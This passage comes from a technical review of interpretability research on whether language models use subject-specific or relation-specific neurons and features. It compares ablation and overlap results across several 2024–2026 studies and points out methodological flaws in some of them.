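The method would include neuron B in the biomedical set but not neuron A, although ablating A would probably hurt performance on biomedical questions more. It can only test neurons that are specific to a subject, and a model may rely more on neurons that are not.

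### Why the sets hardly overlap

In five of the six pairs of subjects, the Jaccard similarity is at most 0.0015 in every model, which is below the roughly 0.010 expected by chance for sets of this size. In Mistral-7B, the quantitative and humanities sets share about nine neurons, whereas random sets would share about 180. Overlap this far below chance is not necessarily evidence that each subject has separate neurons.

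The ranking itself causes much of this low overlap. A neuron's four shares must add up to 1, so it can enter two sets only if two shares are well above 0.25 and the other two are unusually low. Even neurons with no real preference would therefore produce sets that barely overlap. If shares varied only through noise and followed a normal distribution, any two of the four would have a correlation of −1/3, and two top-2% sets would have an expected similarity of about 0.0006. That is within the range of 0.0000 to 0.0015 for the five pairs.

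The sixth pair, biomedical and elementary science, has an overlap of 0.0115 to 0.0162. This is only slightly above chance for random sets but about 20 times what the ranking would produce from noise, so it probably reflects the biology the two subjects share.

The same caution applies to languages, whose neuron sets also overlap less than random sets. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) selected language neurons by a different rule and found overlap between languages, especially those in the same family. The evidence for separate language neurons is therefore the damage caused by disabling them, not the low overlap.

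### Whether the damage to subjects is flat

Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrices for subjects flat. If their accuracy scale runs from 0 to 1, as it seems to, ablating a subject's own set of neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than random ablation did, and ablating another subject's set lowered it by 3 to 8 points more. The specificity gap must lie between 4.5 and 15 points, depending on the model, which is small compared with the language results but not zero. They also describe the damage to subjects as indistinguishable from that of random ablation at every set size, which contradicts their own figures for the 2% sets.

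The paper also gives 2.4 as the highest ratio of own-subject damage to other damage in any model. But in the model where the other damage averages 0.031, the own-subject damage is at least 0.121, so the ratio there must be at least 3.9.

The paper's account of individual subjects raises a similar problem. It describes the biomedical, quantitative and humanities sets as harming all subjects by comparable amounts, and the elementary science set as harming them all more. But the gaps for the four sets must average at least 4.5 points, so they add up to at least 18. If the first three gaps were close to zero, the elementary science gap would be about 18 points or more, making that set the most selective of all. The matrix must therefore contain some specialisation, but the averages don't show where.

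The ratios for subjects also aren't comparable to those for languages, which run as high as 595 to 1. The subject ratios measure lost accuracy on four-choice questions. Accuracy rarely falls far below the 25% expected from guessing, so a model that starts at 60% can lose only about 35 points. The language ratios measure increases in prediction error, which has no such limit, and they become very large whenever the damage to other languages is close to zero.

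In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested language neurons on answering questions instead of predicting text. They chose neurons in LLaMA2-7B by tracing the model's output score back through the network. Compared with ablating random neurons, ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by a further 13.7 points on questions in Vietnamese, 9.7 points on questions in English and 4.5 points on questions in Chinese. The damage in Vietnamese was only 1.9 times the average damage in the other two languages, which is lower than at least one of the ratios that Armstrong and colleagues found for subjects. Le and Li call these neurons selective but not exclusive, a description that would also suit the subject results. Since the two studies chose their neurons differently, we can't attribute the whole contrast to the test. But some of the gap between languages and subjects probably comes from measuring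 language effects in predicted text and subject effects in answered questions.

### Neurons for single questions

Other researchers have reported neurons specific to a subject, and several of them chose neurons by their effect on the answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, used 552 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. For each question, they used averaged gradients, much as Hanna and colleagues did for connections, to estimate how much every neuron in Llama-2-7B contributed to the right answer. They then multiplied this contribution by

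$$\log\frac{|C|}{c_n + 1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $c_n$ is the number of questions for which neuron $n$ scored highly. The factor is close to zero for a neuron that matters for nearly every question. They also removed neurons that appeared for more than 30% of the questions, many of which promote common words or option letters such as "B" and "C". About 13 neurons per question remained.

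Setting those 13 neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 28% on average, compared with 5% for questions from unrelated fields. The two filters accounted for nearly all of this difference.

| How the neurons were chosen | Change for the question itself | Change for unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | −45.4% | −45.1% |
| Contribution alone, by an earlier method | −85.7% | −85.3% |
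| Contribution, without the logarithmic factor | −82.8% | −74.1% |
| With the factor, but keeping common neurons | −59.3% | −33.6% |
| Both filters | −27.7% | −5.0% |

The neurons that contribute most are common to many questions, and removing them harms performance on everything. The neurons left after filtering these out are more specific but have less effect. These results are consistent with general-purpose neurons doing much of the computation while a few others help to select the answer.

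Chen and colleagues searched for neurons for one question at a time and compared that question with questions from other fields, so the test does not establish that the selective neurons belong to a subject. Neurons found for one chemistry question might have no effect on another. When they pooled the neurons by subject, some subjects shared more neurons than others, with geography and biology among the closest pairs. Subjects also overlapped more than languages did, which agrees with the contrast Armstrong and colleagues found. The language neurons were also more selective. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 56% but slightly improved performance on unrelated questions.

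In one further experiment, which did use new questions, Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons for each of three subjects and used only those neurons' gradients to choose among four options. This gave 96% accuracy in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, about as good as the full model. But they had replaced the wrong options with answers from other subjects, so the right answer to a chemistry question, for example, was usually the only option about chemistry. It could usually be found by recognising the subject, which is much easier than knowing the fact. There were also only about 20 questions per subject.

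### Subjects, benchmarks and formats

In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 subjects, including chemistry and history. For each subject, they took the 500 neurons in each layer of Qwen2.5-3B with the highest average activation at the last token of the prompt. Related subjects had more of these neurons in common than unrelated ones, but even unrelated subjects shared many. The subjects largely shared neurons in the early layers, differed most clearly in the middle layers, and became less distinct again towards the end.

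Pan and colleagues tested the neurons by amplifying the top 100 in a layer by 50% and the other 400 by 20%. They did this only in the 21 layers where it had helped on a separate set of questions. Average accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%. Chemistry gained 5.3 points, history did not change and philosophy lost 5. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the same procedure lowered chemistry by 0.4 points. They did not test whether amplifying history's neurons would also help on chemistry questions, so even the smaller model's gain in chemistry can't be credited to chemistry neurons.

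In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks: three on law and one each on mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. They ranked neurons, including units inside the attention layers, by activation times gradient, and ablated the top 0.5% for each benchmark. In three of the models, this mostly lowered scores on the benchmark used to select the neurons. In the two Qwen3 models, scores on nearly every benchmark fell close to zero. The researchers then excluded the neurons shared by all seven lists, and reported that the damage became mostly specific to the selected benchmark in the remaining models too. The shared neurons made up 37% of the list in Llama-3.1-8B and none of it in GPT-OSS-20B.

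Lost knowledge probably does not explain this damage. On the physical reasoning benchmark, which offers two choices, accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell from 79% to zero. A model that had lost only the facts would still guess right about half the time, so the ablation probably stopped it from giving a valid answer. The random controls were also erratic. Ablating random neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the score on one legal benchmark from 14.2% to 43.6%. The benchmarks also differ in language and format, so neurons specific to a benchmark may not be specific to its subject.

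The three legal benchmarks help a little with this problem, because they cover Chinese, US and Swiss law and are not all in the same language. Onami and colleagues found relatively high overlap among the benchmarks' neurons in five models. In three models, they also found a weak tendency for the neurons of one benchmark to affect the others. But all three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so part of the overlap could come from the format.

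Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much difference the format makes. They studied six mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer is split into many smaller blocks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. For chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains and about 6% for random sets. These overlaps correspond to Jaccard values of roughly 0.41–0.59, 0.08–0.14 and 0.03, respectively.

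But when Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same kind of content, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Format alone therefore makes a large difference. When they limited the comparison to kinds of token that occur in every domain, most of the gap between domains remained, so the neurons evidently respond to more than subject vocabulary.

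*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tasks by the brain network that supports them in humans. The models' neurons for two tasks overlapped substantially when the tasks depend on the same network and were largely distinct otherwise. Chemistry and history questions could both fall into the same category, so a model could have distinct neurons for different kinds of thinking but few or none for different subjects.

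### Reasons for the disagreement

| Study | Domains compared | Neurons selected by | Test of selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Four broad subjects | Share of activity | Ablation, less one random set |
| Chen and colleagues | Single questions from six school subjects | Contribution to the answer, after two filters | Suppression, compared with unrelated questions |
| Pan and colleagues | 14 subjects | Highest activation | Amplification on new questions of the same subject |
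| Onami and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | Activation times gradient, with and without common neurons | Ablation on new questions from every benchmark |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code | Size of contribution to the layer's output | Overlap, compared with a second sample |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat neurons that several subjects share. Keeping the strongest neurons highlights the shared ones, while filtering out shared neurons leaves those that look specific to a subject. Both findings can be true of the same model. Filtering can miss some shared neurons, however. Onami and colleagues removed only neurons common to all seven benchmarks, so a neuron common to six of them would still count as specific.

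How a study defines a domain matters at least as much. The sharpest divisions appear between languages and code, and between benchmarks that differ in format. For academic subjects in the same language and format, the evidence suggests that the neurons partly overlap and are modestly selective. None of these studies identified neurons using one set of chemistry questions, ablated them, and then compared the loss on new chemistry questions with the loss on history questions in the same format.

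Neurons that distinguish subjects do not necessarily affect the answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a few neurons whether a model's answer would be wrong. Across six domains, including general knowledge, law, science and code, the classifiers scored an average of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so different neurons signalled errors in different domains. Yet setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers in their own domain by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The selection was also unstable, since repeating the training on the same domain with a different random seed gave sets of neurons with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467.

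## Feature overlap within and between subjects

No published study seems to have extracted feature circuits for chemistry, geography and history and measured how much they overlap. The closest comparison of academic subjects, by Armstrong and colleagues, used neurons. Features would suit this question better because they mix unrelated concepts less often. Studies that compare sets of features have covered facts of a single kind, categories of remembered conversation, or abstract concepts such as truthfulness. They can still indicate how much overlap to expect when a model does similar things, and what besides the subject can raise or lower the overlap score.

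### Different entities, same question

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, in four domains: US states, books, products and paintings. Each domain has one question, which is repeated for many entities. For example, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is repeated with Dallas replaced by Oakland and 48 other cities. All four questions take two steps to answer, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

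They used a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features, each of which can write to several later layers. For each prompt, they kept the features that together carried 95% of the influence on the answer, typically 200 to 700 features. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets from different prompts.

| Question | Entities | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
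| Capital of the state containing a city | 50 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 21 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 14 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 12 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

These scores almost certainly compare different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, although Birardi and Paulo present them as the overlap between differently worded prompts about the same entity. They report 1,225, 210, 91 and 66 pairs, which are exactly the numbers of pairs that can be formed from groups of 50, 21, 14 and 12 entities. Those groups add up to the 97 entities in the study.

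If the sets are equal in size, a similarity of 0.465 means that two US cities share about 63% of their features. For paintings, the figure is about 44%. Two sets of 500 features drawn at random from 2.5 million would have an expected similarity of about 0.0001, so all four scores are far above chance. This is to be expected, since the prompts within a domain use the same question.

### Early and late layers

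Features overlap 1.4 to 3.0 times as much in the early layers as in the late ones. This fits the idea that models apply shared steps to different content. The same features near the input can process "the capital of" for every state, while features near the output have to make Austin more likely in one prompt and Sacramento more likely in another.

Birardi and Paulo looked at Dallas and Oakland in more detail. The two graphs share 148 features, while 55 appear only for Dallas and 62 only for Oakland. Their method also labels each feature by how it responds to a few related prompts. Of the shared features, 119 have the same label in both graphs. These carry about half of the total influence on each answer, and 75% to 100% of the influence in layers 0 to 5.

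The other 29 common features have different labels in the two graphs. Fifteen of them are labeled "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. A feature that is active in both cases can't be selecting Austin, so it probably does something more general, such as preparing the model to name a capital. That would be a shared step close to the output. This example is not typical, because Dallas and Oakland have more features in common than about 93% of the pairs of US cities.

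Counting features also understates the contrast between layers, because it treats weak and strong features alike. Features with the same label in both graphs carry 40% to 75% of the influence in the early layers, depending on the domain, but only 4% to 16% in the late layers. These figures exclude features whose label changes, including most of the "Say" features, so the actual sharing in the late layers must be higher.

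A simpler explanation for the early overlap is that the first layers respond largely to particular words. One feature in layer 0, for example, responds almost only to "iPhone". Prompts in the same domain share most of their words, so they would activate the same features for "capital", "state" and "containing" even if the model used completely separate circuits for each subject. According to the standard account of recall, the model also begins to retrieve facts about the entity in the early and middle layers. Any features specific to Dallas at that stage would be outnumbered by features for the rest of the sentence. Comparing the features at "Dallas" separately from those at "is" would show whether the early layers treat all entities alike.

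### Translations

Anthropic researchers held the subject constant and varied the language in an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took paragraphs on a variety of topics, had them translated into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they calculated the intersection over union of these features at each layer, with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Translations shared many features in the middle layers but few near the input and output. The middle-layer overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

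That experiment kept the content the same but changed the words, and the features in the first layers overlapped little. Birardi and Paulo changed the content while keeping most of the wording, and found that overlap was generally highest in the first layers. These results suggest that overlap in the early layers depends mainly on wording. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different models and counted different features. Anthropic's researchers counted every active feature, including those with no effect on the next word, while Birardi and Paulo counted only influential ones.

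The middle layers are therefore the best place to look for a difference between chemistry and geography, with prompts worded as similarly as possible. "The symbol of gold is" and "The country of the Nile is" would be a better pair than the two prompts that began this report. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this approach to language, comparing the active features for Serbian sentences in the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, where only the script changes, and for Serbian and Russian sentences in Cyrillic, where only the language changes. Other pairs differ only in wording. A similar design could also vary subject matter, although it is harder to change a sentence's subject matter without changing some of its words.

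### The missing comparison between domains

Birardi and Paulo do not report the overlap between domains, such as between the graphs for Dallas and for Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks*. If that overlap were 0.28, the domain would hardly matter, because the graphs for two paintings overlap by only 0.286. An overlap of 0.05 would mean that the two domains rely on mostly different features. Even then, the difference might come from the relation or the type of answer rather than the subject, because each domain contains only one question. With several questions per domain, researchers could compare two questions about US geography with each other before comparing either with a question about art.

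Differences in the existing scores are also weak evidence that some subjects have more unified circuits than others. The score for US states is well above the score for paintings, but other differences between the two domains could explain the gap. City names are short, while painting titles vary a lot in length, and the transcoder leaves more of the model's computation unexplained on the paintings prompts than on those of any other domain.

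The study does establish that some of the features that differ between entities hold the content. Birardi and Paulo tested this by suppressing the features for one entity and amplifying those for another, to see if the model would switch to the second entity's answer. For each pair of entities, they tried seven combinations of features at a range of strengths and kept the best result. An earlier post on the project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, listed such experiments as planned.

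| Domain | Best combination and strength | Best of three random sets | One fixed setting | Random sets, same fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The percentages are the share of swaps that produced the second entity's answer. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the first column, but the chosen features also beat random ones under the fixed setting. For US states, the most effective single combination changed the state and capital features but not the city features. The rest of the circuit then processed the new content, as it did when Anthropic researchers swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of these swaps stayed within one domain, so they don't show whether the features shared by Texas and California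 would also work for gold.

### Categories of remembered facts

One study, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports overlap both within and across categories. It examined assistants that save facts from conversations and use them later. The model performs three operations, each with its own prompt. It extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact (Manage), and answers questions from the stored facts (Read).

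In 200 attribution graphs for the Write operation in Qwen-3 8B, graphs from the same category had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.276, compared with 0.153 for graphs from different categories. For graphs with equal numbers of features, these averages correspond to sharing about 43% of features within a category and 27% across categories. If chemistry and geography followed the same pattern, each subject would have some features of its own and share many with the other.

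But Mao and colleagues do not define the categories. They could be topics, such as travel and food, or the types of question in the benchmark, which include questions about dates and about facts that have changed. The task also differs from factual recall, since the model only has to find information in the conversation. It can record that someone is planning a trip to Hawaii without knowing where Hawaii is. Conversations in the same category probably also use similar words, which could account for part of the gap. Some of the overlap across categories must come from the prompt format, because every Write prompt contains the same instruction and ends with the same opening of a structured answer.

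Mao and colleagues also compared different operations, using the 30 features that recurred most often in each. In Qwen-3 8B, Write and Read shared six of these features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.111), and Write and Manage shared three (0.053). When the researchers switched to another memory system, which words its prompts differently and stores facts in another form, the new Write operation shared only five features with the old one (0.091), slightly fewer than Write and Read had shared within one system. The list also changed with the number of stored facts the model retrieved. Lists made with one, three or ten retrieved facts had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.71 with the list made with five.

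In Qwen-3 8B, Write and Read share a group of features around layer 34 of 36, which complicates the idea that late layers hold specific content. The most frequent of these features appeared in 45 of 60 held-out Write graphs and was linked to 96 different types of content word. Zeroing the group lowered the probability of the right answer in Read about 47 times as much as zeroing a random feature in the same layer.

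These late features do not seem to carry the answers themselves. Mao and colleagues copied the activations of ten of them from one Read prompt into an unrelated one. This changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, but never to the first prompt's answer. They conclude that the features control how the model uses information in its context. Factual recall may have a similar group of late features that helps the model state a fact on any subject, but this experiment does not test for one. The method also favours shared features, because it selects those that recur across many prompts.

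### Truthfulness and reasoning

Work on concepts such as truthfulness, which are further removed from school subjects, illustrates a difference between similar directions and shared features. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations, for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. The reasoning probe had to distinguish questions that require several linked facts from questions that require only one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the largest cosine similarity between any two directions was 0.069 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

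This number does not measure how many features two concepts have in common. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, each of length 1, and two probes use them in different combinations:

$$u = w_1 + w_2, \qquad v = w_1 - w_2, \qquad u \cdot v = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The probes are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, but both rely on the same two features, so the Jaccard similarity of their feature sets is 1. The cosine of 0.069 is also weak evidence about the model, because Palit and colleagues measured it after removing from each direction whatever it shared with the earlier ones, which makes the directions perpendicular by design. They interpret the result as a property of the model's geometry, but they would have needed to measure the angles before this step to show that.

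Palit and colleagues' ablation experiments are more useful. For each prompt, they compared the usual attribution graph, which traces what led to the next word, with one that traces what led to a probe's score. The results for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

| Features ablated | Truthfulness score afterwards (41.87 before) | Prompts where the next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | 29.84 | 25% |
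| Only in the next word's graph | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 2.93 | 67% |

The features found in only one graph mattered mostly for that graph's target, and the common features mattered for both. The separation was clearer for toxicity, where ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score by more than half and never changed the next word. But in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the truthfulness probe's own features had almost no effect even on the probe. Researchers could likewise divide features into those used for chemistry, geography, or both, and test each group separately.

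The toxicity result is also a reason to be careful when using probes to study subjects. A chemistry probe and a geography probe might overlap little just because the model recognises the two subjects with different features, even if it uses the same features to recall facts about both.

### How splitting changes the score

Researchers often call the features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder its dictionary. The dictionary's size and training settings affect what counts as one feature. Birardi and Paulo cite earlier work on feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Feature splitting can change the measured overlap between subjects even though the model stays the same.

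In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary yields four features for chemistry and four for geography. Both sets include feature A, which responds to whatever a question is about, such as gold or the Nile, and feature B, which promotes short factual answers. A larger dictionary splits A into A1 and A2.

| Dictionary | Chemistry | Geography | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A, B, C, D | A, B, E, F | 2/6 = 0.33 |
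| Larger, with A1 for substances and A2 for places | A1, B, C, D | A2, B, E, F | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Larger, with A1 and A2 both active for both subjects | A1, A2, B, C, D | A1, A2, B, E, F | 3/7 = 0.43 |

In the second row, the similarity falls by more than half, although A1 and A2 might have the same effect on the rest of the model. The third row shows that splitting can also raise the score if both parts are active for both subjects. Near-duplicate features cause the same problem, because the formula counts two almost identical features as completely different when one is slightly more active on chemistry prompts. A dictionary that is too small may combine a chemistry feature and a geography feature into one and make the subjects look more alike than they are.

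Mao and colleagues measured how much the choice of dictionary matters by replacing one set of transcoders with another while keeping Gemma-3 4B, the prompts and the procedure the same. Both sets had about 16,000 features per layer but differed in how many are typically active at once. The overlap between Write and Read fell from 0.277 to 0.15, or from 13 common features among the top 30 to about eight. That drop is as large as the drop between categories in their main experiment (0.276 to 0.153), although the two comparisons involve different models and feature sets. The late group of common features stayed in the same layer, so its location depended less on the choice of transcoders than the overlap score did. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, also found hints that different sparse models may break down the same mechanism in different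 ways.

Chance can also affect a dictionary, because training starts from random values and a second run may divide the same activations into different features. The numbering is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore have to use the same dictionary for both subjects, but the result still depends on how that dictionary divided the activations. Repeating the comparison with several dictionaries would show how much the score varies, and a high score from all of them would be much better evidence than a high score from one.

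### Features for the prompt format

Features for punctuation, common words and prompt format, by contrast, raise the score. In the earlier invented example, chemistry and geography had 200 features each and shared 40, for a similarity of 0.11. Suppose that all the prompts begin with "The" and end with "is", and that this adds the same 100 features to both sets. Each set now has 300 features, 140 of them shared, and the similarity rises to 140/460, or 0.30, even though the model handles chemistry and geography the same way as before.

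Some of these features are hard to recognise from a single prompt. Birardi and Paulo describe one that seemed to respond to "is" in the Dallas prompt. When they tried other prompts, it also responded to "the" and "as", but only when the next word was "capital", so they concluded that it promotes that word. Removing every feature that is active on a common word would have removed this one, even though it contributes to the answer. The name-tracking circuits that Li and Subramani found had the opposite problem, because the features that recurred across prompts mostly represented the sentence template.

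One remedy is to run the same procedure on prompts in the same format that require no stored fact, such as "The last word of the list is", and exclude the features that also appear there. This could also remove features that the model uses both for recall and for other tasks, so it would be best to report the score with and without the excluded features.

Another approach is to compare how features are connected, regardless of which features they are. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* does this for 99 public attribution graphs in nine categories, including factual recall. It counts small patterns of connections in each graph and adjusts the counts for the graph's size. This kind of comparison doesn't depend on how features are numbered, and it could detect that chemistry and geography go through similar steps even if they use entirely different features. But splitting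 a feature also changes the connections around it, and two circuits with the same pattern of connections may compute different things.

Ablation depends less on how a dictionary divides its features. If A1 and A2 together do what A did, switching off both should cause about the same damage as switching off A. But ablation still needs a control that intervenes on random features. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps under the fixed setting, random features made the original answer disappear in 74% to 88% of cases, and for books, products and paintings they did so more often than the chosen features. An intervention that strong can stop a model from giving the symbol for gold even if none of the features it changes has anything to do with chemistry.

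## Whether the division follows the subject or the relation

If switching off some features stops a model from giving the symbol for gold but doesn't affect its answer about the Nile, the cause might be the subject, the relation, the type of answer or the wording. The memory head for capitals in Pythia-1.4B raised the same problem. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by changing one thing at a time. The studies that come closest to this have changed the relation while keeping the entity, or the form of the question while keeping the fact.

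### Separate features for countries and relations

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 2 2B for one set of features for China and another for "capital of". They paired each of ten countries with each of three relations (capital, currency and main language).

For each prompt, the researchers took the most active sparse autoencoder features in every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, then treated each remaining set of linked features as a group. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), reports about 70 groups per prompt, two or three of which had a large effect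 on the answer. The group for China was the same whether the prompt asked for the capital or the currency, and the group for "language" was almost the same for China and Nigeria.

The model normally completed the prompt about China's capital with "Beijing", at 97% probability. When the researchers ablated the China group, the top answers became the capitals of other countries (Madrid, Warsaw and Rome). When they ablated the "capital" group instead, the model spread its probability over words such as "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

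They then ablated one group while amplifying another. With the China group ablated and the Nigeria group amplified, a question about China's language should produce "English". The table shows the share of these swaps that worked, and the results for two tasks about words.

| Task | Entity swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
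| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the entity and the relation seem to be largely separate parts that the model can combine freely. The success rates come from prompts worded differently from those used to find the groups of features, and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results. For verbs, the separation mostly failed. When Deng and colleagues swapped only the relation, amplifying the groups for "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never produced the intended answer. They suggest that attention heads may handle these relations better than any group of features does.

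A "capital" group might only signal that the answer should be a city. Nigeria offers a test, because its largest city, Lagos, is not its capital. Before ablation, the model gave Abuja a probability of 85% and Lagos 11%. Ablating the "capital" group lowered Abuja to 3.4% and raised Lagos to 17%. If the group only signaled a city, ablating it should have lowered both probabilities, so it probably carries information specific to capitals. But this is only one country, and the three relations all have different answer types.

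The method also makes a clean separation more likely to appear. Deng and colleagues chose the country and relation groups by hand, partly by looking for groups whose ablation changed the answer as expected. They also discarded features that are active in many contexts, which excluded most of the features that all the prompts might share. When they ablated such features in preliminary tests, the model produced incoherent text.

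Most of the country groups begin in the first layer, while the relation groups lie mainly in the second half of the network. In the staged account of recall, information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the entity. The late relation features may therefore help the model produce the right kind of answer rather than identify the relation in the prompt. They might work equally well for the currency of a country and the currency of a historical empire, but this is untested here because all the facts are about geography.

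### Neurons for a relation

Liu and colleagues studied more varied relations, including a star's constellation, a company's chief executive and a person's occupation. For each of 12 relations, they ranked neurons by how well their average activation distinguished prompts with that relation from prompts with the others, and kept the top 3,000. They counted each output of the three weight matrices in an MLP block as a neuron, so Llama-2-7B has 835,584 neurons by their count.

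They then set the 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts per relation about entities that had not appeared in the search. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Relations varied a lot in how many neurons they depended on. Zeroing only 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still got about 20% of occupations right with 50,000 zeroed. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. If so, one subject could seem to have a more compact circuit than another only because its prompts have fewer possible answers.

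The effects on other relations are more informative about subjects.

| Neurons zeroed for | Relation tested | What the two relations share | Effect on the tested relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's father | A person's mother | Type of entity and answer | Accuracy fell |
| An athlete's sport | An athlete's playing position | Type of entity, topic | Accuracy fell sharply in both models |
| A star's constellation | A landmark's continent | The idea of location | Accuracy fell in both models |
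| A company's chief executive | A company's headquarters | Type of entity | Accuracy rose slightly in both models |
| A landmark's country | A landmark's continent | Type of entity, idea of location | Accuracy rose in the 7B model and fell in the 13B model |

Turning off the neurons for chief executives slightly improved accuracy on headquarters, even though both relations are about companies and the two sets of neurons overlap. If neurons followed subjects, accuracy should have fallen. It did fall on the continents of landmarks, a geography relation, when the neurons for constellations, an astronomy relation, were turned off. Liu and colleagues think this may be because both relations involve location.

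These are single cases among 132 ordered pairs of relations in each model. With 50 test facts, the standard error of an accuracy can be about 7 percentage points, so a few of the matches between the models could be due to chance. The results also differed more broadly between the models. Zeroing the neurons for a landmark's country damaged several other relations about location in the 13B model but not in the 7B model. Both models come from the same family, so the boundaries between relations may depend on model size or on the random values training starts from.

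Overlap in the 7B model is similarly uneven. The sets for fathers and mothers shared 2,053 neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.52. The sets for occupation and playing position shared 297, a similarity of 0.05, compared with about 11 neurons expected by chance. However, the father and mother prompts were about many of the same people, so their high overlap may come from those people rather than from the relations.

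Liu and colleagues argue that only the relation can explain the damage to new facts, because those facts share no entities with the prompts used in the search. But the new facts also share wording and a type of entity with those prompts. Neurons that distinguish constellation prompts from the rest might respond to stars or to the word "constellation". They partly addressed this by also searching for neurons tied to types of entity, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a" that state no relation. In the 13B model, the neurons for companies overlapped with those for the chief executive relation, and the neurons for landmarks overlapped with those for the continent relation. Most neurons were still in either an entity set or a relation set, but not both.

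### One property in several subjects

Another line of work suggests that even "relation" may be too narrow a category. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximates each relation by a single linear map. If $s$ is the vector for an entity and $o$ is the vector from which the model predicts the answer, the approximation for relation $r$ is

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

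with the same matrix $W_r$ and offset $b_r$ for every entity. For almost half of the relations tested, this simple map matched the model's own answer more than 60% of the time. For others, such as a company's chief executive, it often failed, which suggests that the model does something more complicated.

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested whether each relation has its own map by applying every map to the entities of all the other relations, where a relation-specific map should be useless. It found that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations. For example, the map for the country of a capital city and the map for the country of a food both extract a property the paper calls "country of X". The paper also showed that a collection of maps can be compressed considerably with little loss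 of accuracy, as one would expect if many maps repeat the same few properties.

This is the clearest evidence that a division can cut across subjects, because food and geography are different subjects. If the division follows the relation, "Sushi originated in" and "The Nile River is located in" would have more in common than two geography prompts, one completed by a country and the other by a length. But the maps describe how information is arranged in the model's vectors. If one map works for both sushi and Tokyo, the model represents their countries in a similar form, though it could still use different attention heads to read them out.

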